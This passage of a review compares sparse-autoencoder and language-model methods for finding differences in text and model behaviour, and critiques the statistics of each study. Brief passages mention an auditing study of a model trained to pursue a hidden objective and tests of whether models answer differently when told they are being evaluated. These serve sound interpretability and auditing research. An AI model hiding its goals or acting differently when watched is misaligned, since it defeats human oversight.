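The hit rate also depends heavily on the length of the list. With 20 hypotheses about the speeches, 75% passed. With 100, 33% did. If the longer list contained the same 15 hits, its other 80 hypotheses supplied only 18 more, a rate of 23%. Some of the drop is probably an effect of the test, because the regression tests each concept alongside 99 others instead of 19. Of the 33 hypotheses that passed, 28 were also additional to the phrases, which is 85% of the significant hypotheses but only 28% of all those generated.

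Generating hypotheses about the speeches cost 19 cents and took three minutes with BERTopic, $1.29 and 18 minutes with HypotheSAEs, $11 and nearly ten hours with HypoGeniC, and $70 and 15 hours with NLParam. BERTopic also cost the least per confirmed hypothesis, at about 2 cents, compared with 9 cents for HypotheSAEs, $2.20 for HypoGeniC and $8.70 for NLParam. But the 7-cent difference between BERTopic and HypotheSAEs is too small to matter, and most users would prefer the 15 confirmed hypotheses from HypotheSAEs to the 10 from BERTopic.

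### Differences within a group

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a separate team tested the same kind of pipeline on planted differences. The paper addresses a common problem in social science, where a researcher wants to know how two groups differ within some context, such as policy debates, rather than overall.

The researchers built two collections, A and B, from summaries of bills in Congress. The collections differed in six topics, three about government and the economy and three about social policy. For example, the health bills in A might be about mental health and those in B about the drug industry. The task was to find the three social-policy differences, and the researchers made it harder by including fewer bills on social topics in A and more in B. A language model scored each hypothesis 1 if it matched the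 planted difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was distinct. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the relative weight of the social topics in A at the top.

| Method | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with ordinary selection | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SAE with selection adjusted for topic | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Direct prompting, better of two versions | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
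| Random texts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Examples of the true differences | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The fourth row is a null control, for which the researchers split 20 random texts into two arbitrary halves and asked a language model what distinguished them. Once the social topics were rarer in A, the ordinary SAE method scored about the same as this control. Direct prompting scored below it, probably because the model reported the larger differences in government topics, which don't count toward the score.

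The adjusted method's results came close to those in the last row, where the language model saw examples of each true difference. The method subtracts each topic's average from the features and the outcome before the regression and gives rare topics more weight. This is easy with an SAE because its features are fixed before anyone selects among them, so the analyst only has to change the regression. Showing the language model the topic labels in one version of direct prompting barely helped.

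The design favours the adjustment, since only the social-policy differences counted and the adjusted method was given the labels of exactly those topics. In a small follow-up on real speeches and classroom transcripts, two experts per dataset rated the hypotheses that only one of the two SAE methods had found. Hypotheses from the adjusted method averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those from the ordinary method averaged 2.50. This is weak evidence at most, since there were only five hypotheses for each method, and it only compares two ways of using SAEs.

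### Finding differences between language models

Two studies used SAEs to find how language models differ in behaviour, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs find larger differences than language models do, at a lower cost. Kempf and colleagues report that a better language-model baseline does about as well as SAEs.

The first of these studies included six comparisons. Three compared one recent model, such as Grok-4, with nine others to find what set it apart. One compared a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. The last two compared a model's answers to coding problems with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated, or that it was in real use. The SAE belonged to a separate model that read all the answers. In the baselines, a language model described the differences between answers to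 the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered its descriptions.

Each method could offer up to ten hypotheses per comparison. A judge marked which answers had each property, and a hypothesis counted as valid if the property was more than one percentage point more frequent in the predicted set. SAE hypotheses passed more often than the baselines' in the three comparisons with many models and about as often in the other three. The paper lists the valid hypotheses, which gives these counts:

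| Method | Valid, many models | Valid, two sets of answers | Average difference, many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 10 | 15 | 27 points |
| Language model, summarised | 9 | 23 | 8 points |
| Language model, clustered | 11 | 23 | 15 points |

When there were many models to compare, the SAE found larger differences than the baselines did, such as Grok-4's requests for more context, which were 46 points more frequent than the next model's. It didn't find more differences than the baselines, and with only two sets of answers it found fewer.

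None of these counts is confirmatory, because the judge checked the hypotheses on the same answers that suggested them. The threshold is also low. If two models have the same 5% rate of showing a property, and each gives 1,000 answers, chance alone will produce a difference of more than one percentage point in the predicted direction about 15% of the time.

The baselines used seven to eight times as many tokens as the SAE in the comparisons with many models and about twice as many in the others. The gap grows with the number of models because the SAE processes each model's answers once and can reuse the result, whereas the baselines have to process them again for every new comparison.

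Kempf and colleagues tested hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts, so their results are confirmatory. They compared two altered models with the originals, and an older version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer one. For the altered models, hypotheses from both methods identified the right model more than 87% of the time on average. For the Gemini versions, the SAE's accuracy was 72% and the other method's was 63%.

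Each method found differences that the other missed or described only vaguely. Only the language-model method identified that the model trained to give risky financial advice wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Only the SAE method explicitly identified that the newer Gemini used more mathematical notation. The researchers confirmed this by counting the answers with typeset equations, which had risen from 5% to 11% of the total. The SAE method's description of the harmful advice applied to 17% of the held-out prompts and the language-model method's to 3%, with accuracy above 96% for both.

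These averages cover only the hypotheses that passed an earlier check, so a method can look accurate even if many of its hypotheses failed. Before the held-out test, a judge checked every hypothesis on the data that had suggested it, and the researchers dropped those that failed. The language model's hypotheses usually passed more often than the SAE's. In the comparison where neither method found the planted assumption about the user's gender, the SAE method was set to produce 40 hypotheses, but its averages rest on only 15.

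The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. The SAE's clear advantage in the earlier study came from comparing many models, which Kempf and colleagues didn't do. When comparing only two models or two sets of answers, both studies found that hypotheses from SAEs and language models held up about equally often. The papers also share an author, Neel Nanda, so the disagreement isn't between opposing groups.

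### Changes during a training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. They took 900 game records from one successful training run, processed them with a separate model and an SAE of 262,000 features, and looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training.

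Many of these features were too narrow to be interesting alone. One responded to royal titles and another to the word "empire". The researchers therefore had a language model drop the dull ones and group the rest into what they call Meta-Features, such as one for playing the part of Napoleon. For comparison, another set of language models summarised each game, then each batch of games, and proposed 14 hypotheses from the summaries.

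The test used pairs of 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late. A language model guessed which came earlier, first without help and then with a hypothesis such as "agents ask more questions to gather intelligence". By the researchers' count, 26 of 29 grouped features were significant, as were 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summaries. The confidence interval for the share of grouped features that were significant runs from 74% to 96%, well above the other two. There were too few hypotheses to tell whether the single features did better than the summaries.

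The way the researchers chose the excerpts makes these rates hard to interpret. For a hypothesis that a behaviour increases, they drew the late excerpt from places where the feature was active and the early one at random. A judge could then succeed by picking the excerpt that showed the behaviour. A feature that was equally common throughout training could pass if its label described it well, so the test partly measures how accurate the labels are. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average improvement for features was 7 points instead of 8. That is reassuring, but the average doesn't show how much of the 44 to 53 point gains for the best grouped features would have remained.

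It is also unclear what counted as significant. The results include three example hypotheses from each source. None of those from single features or summaries has a p-value below 0.05, and the three from summaries are all above 0.6. Perhaps the printed p-values include a correction for multiple tests and the counts of significant hypotheses do not. Either way, all the excerpts came from the training run that had suggested the hypotheses, so a significant result is weak evidence of what another run would do.

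### What people could do with the hypotheses

Yan and colleagues ran two studies with people, and the results differed sharply from the language model's ratings. In the first, three developers of the Diplomacy system rated 54 hypotheses on whether each was clear enough to apply and whether they would want to explore it further. They did not know where each hypothesis came from.

| Source | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Passed the excerpt test |
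|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The developers liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but those did worst in the test. Expert ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing. The test may have been unfair to these hypotheses, though, because a claim that the model becomes more willing to take risks describes a whole game, and 250 tokens may not contain a single risky move.

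In the second study, 32 volunteers took the excerpt test themselves, using 12 grouped features and six hypotheses from summaries. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Their accuracy was higher with 7 of the 12 grouped features and with one of the six hypotheses from summaries. It was 100% with a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence and 0% with one about the model having less trouble with its tools.

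Those extremes rest on very few answers. The study collected 277, or about eight for each hypothesis with the hint and eight without. The difference between 7 of 12 and 1 of 6 could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). The study does show that a hypothesis that helps a language model may not help a person. Some hints even seemed to mislead people, perhaps because they thought they saw the behaviour when neither excerpt contained it.

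The researchers then put the hypotheses to use by adding ten behaviours from the grouped features, such as building coalitions, to the instructions of a model that had never trained on the game. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. This is the only result in the study that tests whether the behaviours help a player win, but the evidence is weak. The paper describes ten games with the extra instructions and ten without, and reports a t statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006. If the spreads it gives are standard deviations, those figures fit 20 games in each group. With ten, the t statistic would be about 2.06 and the p-value about 0.05.

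Even if the improvement were solid, ten sensible pieces of advice from a strategy guide, or from the summaries, might have raised the score as much. A third group of games played with that advice would have shown whether the SAE's hypotheses helped more.

### Tests on new behaviour

A few hypotheses have passed stronger tests, in which researchers collected new data on model behaviour after forming the hypothesis. The best example in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* concerns Tulu-3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 items from its training data, SAE features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. The researchers read the texts and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to look for odd correlations had not reported this one.

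The researchers then wrote new prompts and gave them to Tulu-3. The model had learned the phrase and used it most when a problem had several parts and a named character. It sometimes used it even for programming questions. A related model that had not been trained on these data never used it. Because the researchers wrote the prompts after forming the hypothesis and varied the suspected triggers one at a time, the test also gives some evidence about cause.

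The same researchers noticed that successive OpenAI models seemed increasingly inclined to treat objects as people during role-play. They generated 185 new role-play prompts to test this and found the same trend. But an SAE with 65,000 features produces an enormous number of possible pairs, and people made these two discoveries by reading through the most promising ones. The discoveries show that the tool can find something real and odd. To estimate its hit rate, we would need to know how many other pairs the researchers followed up without success.

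In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams could use SAEs, but they could also search the training data and question the model. Because the study measured the success of teams, it doesn't show how often SAE hypotheses were correct.

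Failures matter just as much for laboratory tests, which are expensive, and for system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. When a card names one feature and an intervention confirming it, readers learn a fact about that feature but almost nothing about the method.

### The published counts side by side

In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, a probe selected 162 SAE features and a language model labeled each with the concept behind it. Of these labels, 46% passed a standard check and 25% passed a harder one. These rates apply only to the labels.

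| Study | SAE hypotheses | Passed | Other generators | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues, three datasets | 60 | 45 | 24, 23 and 20 of 60; 30 of 60 with the SAE replaced | The concept predicts the outcome on held-out texts, alongside 19 others |
| Movva and colleagues, speeches only | 100 | 33 | None | The same, with a longer list |
| *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* | 3 per run | Average match of 0.38 to 0.56; 0.70 to 0.73 when adjusted | 0.07 to 0.33 | The hypothesis matches a planted difference |
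| *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 60 | 25 | 32 and 34, each of up to 60 | The property is over one point more frequent in the answers already explored |
| Kempf and colleagues | 40 per comparison, before filtering | No count | Similar accuracy and frequency | No threshold; average scores on held-out prompts |
| Yan and colleagues, grouped features | 29 | 26 | 3 of 14 | The hypothesis helps a language model date an excerpt |
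| Yan and colleagues, single features | 20 | 9 | 3 of 14 | The same |
| Yan and colleagues, volunteers | 12 | 7 | 1 of 6 | Accuracy is higher with the hypothesis, by any amount |
| *SAE-Audit* | 162 | 46%, or 25% on a harder check | – | The label fits the feature |

Averaging the "Passed" column would be a mistake because similar rates can come from very different tests. Rates of about 45% appear for single Diplomacy features, the labels in the clinical-trial study, and the Pythia features that passed a removal test, but these three tests have almost nothing in common. Only the studies by Movva and colleagues and by Kempf and colleagues compare SAEs with other methods of generating hypotheses and use real data that was not used to generate those hypotheses. Only one of these two studies has a clear winner.

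### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. HypoGeniC reads a limited number of examples and, in this comparison, used a small model to propose hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues' baseline uses all the data, which is also the SAE's main strength. No one has published a test of that baseline on the headlines, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 45 and 20 would remain.

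The level of abstraction also matters, because SAE hypotheses are often about specific words. In one of Kempf and colleagues' comparisons, the language model's hypotheses averaged 4.17 on a five-point scale of abstraction and the SAE's averaged 2.71. Testing on short excerpts favours the SAE, because an excerpt either contains a specific term, such as a royal title, or doesn't. Testing on complete answers is fair to both methods. Headlines are so short that an excerpt is almost the complete text, which may be one reason SAEs do well on them.

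Most of these tests also depend on language-model judges, which are sometimes inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues found two answers that both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one as assuming a female user. A different judge model disagreed with the first about which of two language models made this assumption more often in English. Such errors matter more for subtle hypotheses than for ones about tables or punctuation, so they probably hide some of the differences an auditor would care about most.

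In Yan and colleagues' study, three judge models from different developers barely agreed on the excerpts when they had no hypothesis (0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a hypothesis, agreement rose to 0.61. The researchers take this as a sign that the hypotheses describe something real in the text. The hypotheses do, but agreement about which excerpt mentions an empire, for example, doesn't show whether such mentions became more common.

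Finally, predicting an outcome does not necessarily make a hypothesis useful, and even an unsurprising feature can provide useful information. Yan and colleagues had a second training run that failed to improve. Looking back, they found that an SAE feature connected with the command for ending a phase of the game had begun to separate the two runs at step 6, while the rewards did not diverge until step 9. Only the good run had learned to use the command. Three steps of warning would be useful on a project costing about $30,000, but the researchers already knew which run had failed when they picked the feature, and any two runs will differ in something. To test this warning, they would have to specify the feature and a threshold before the next run starts.
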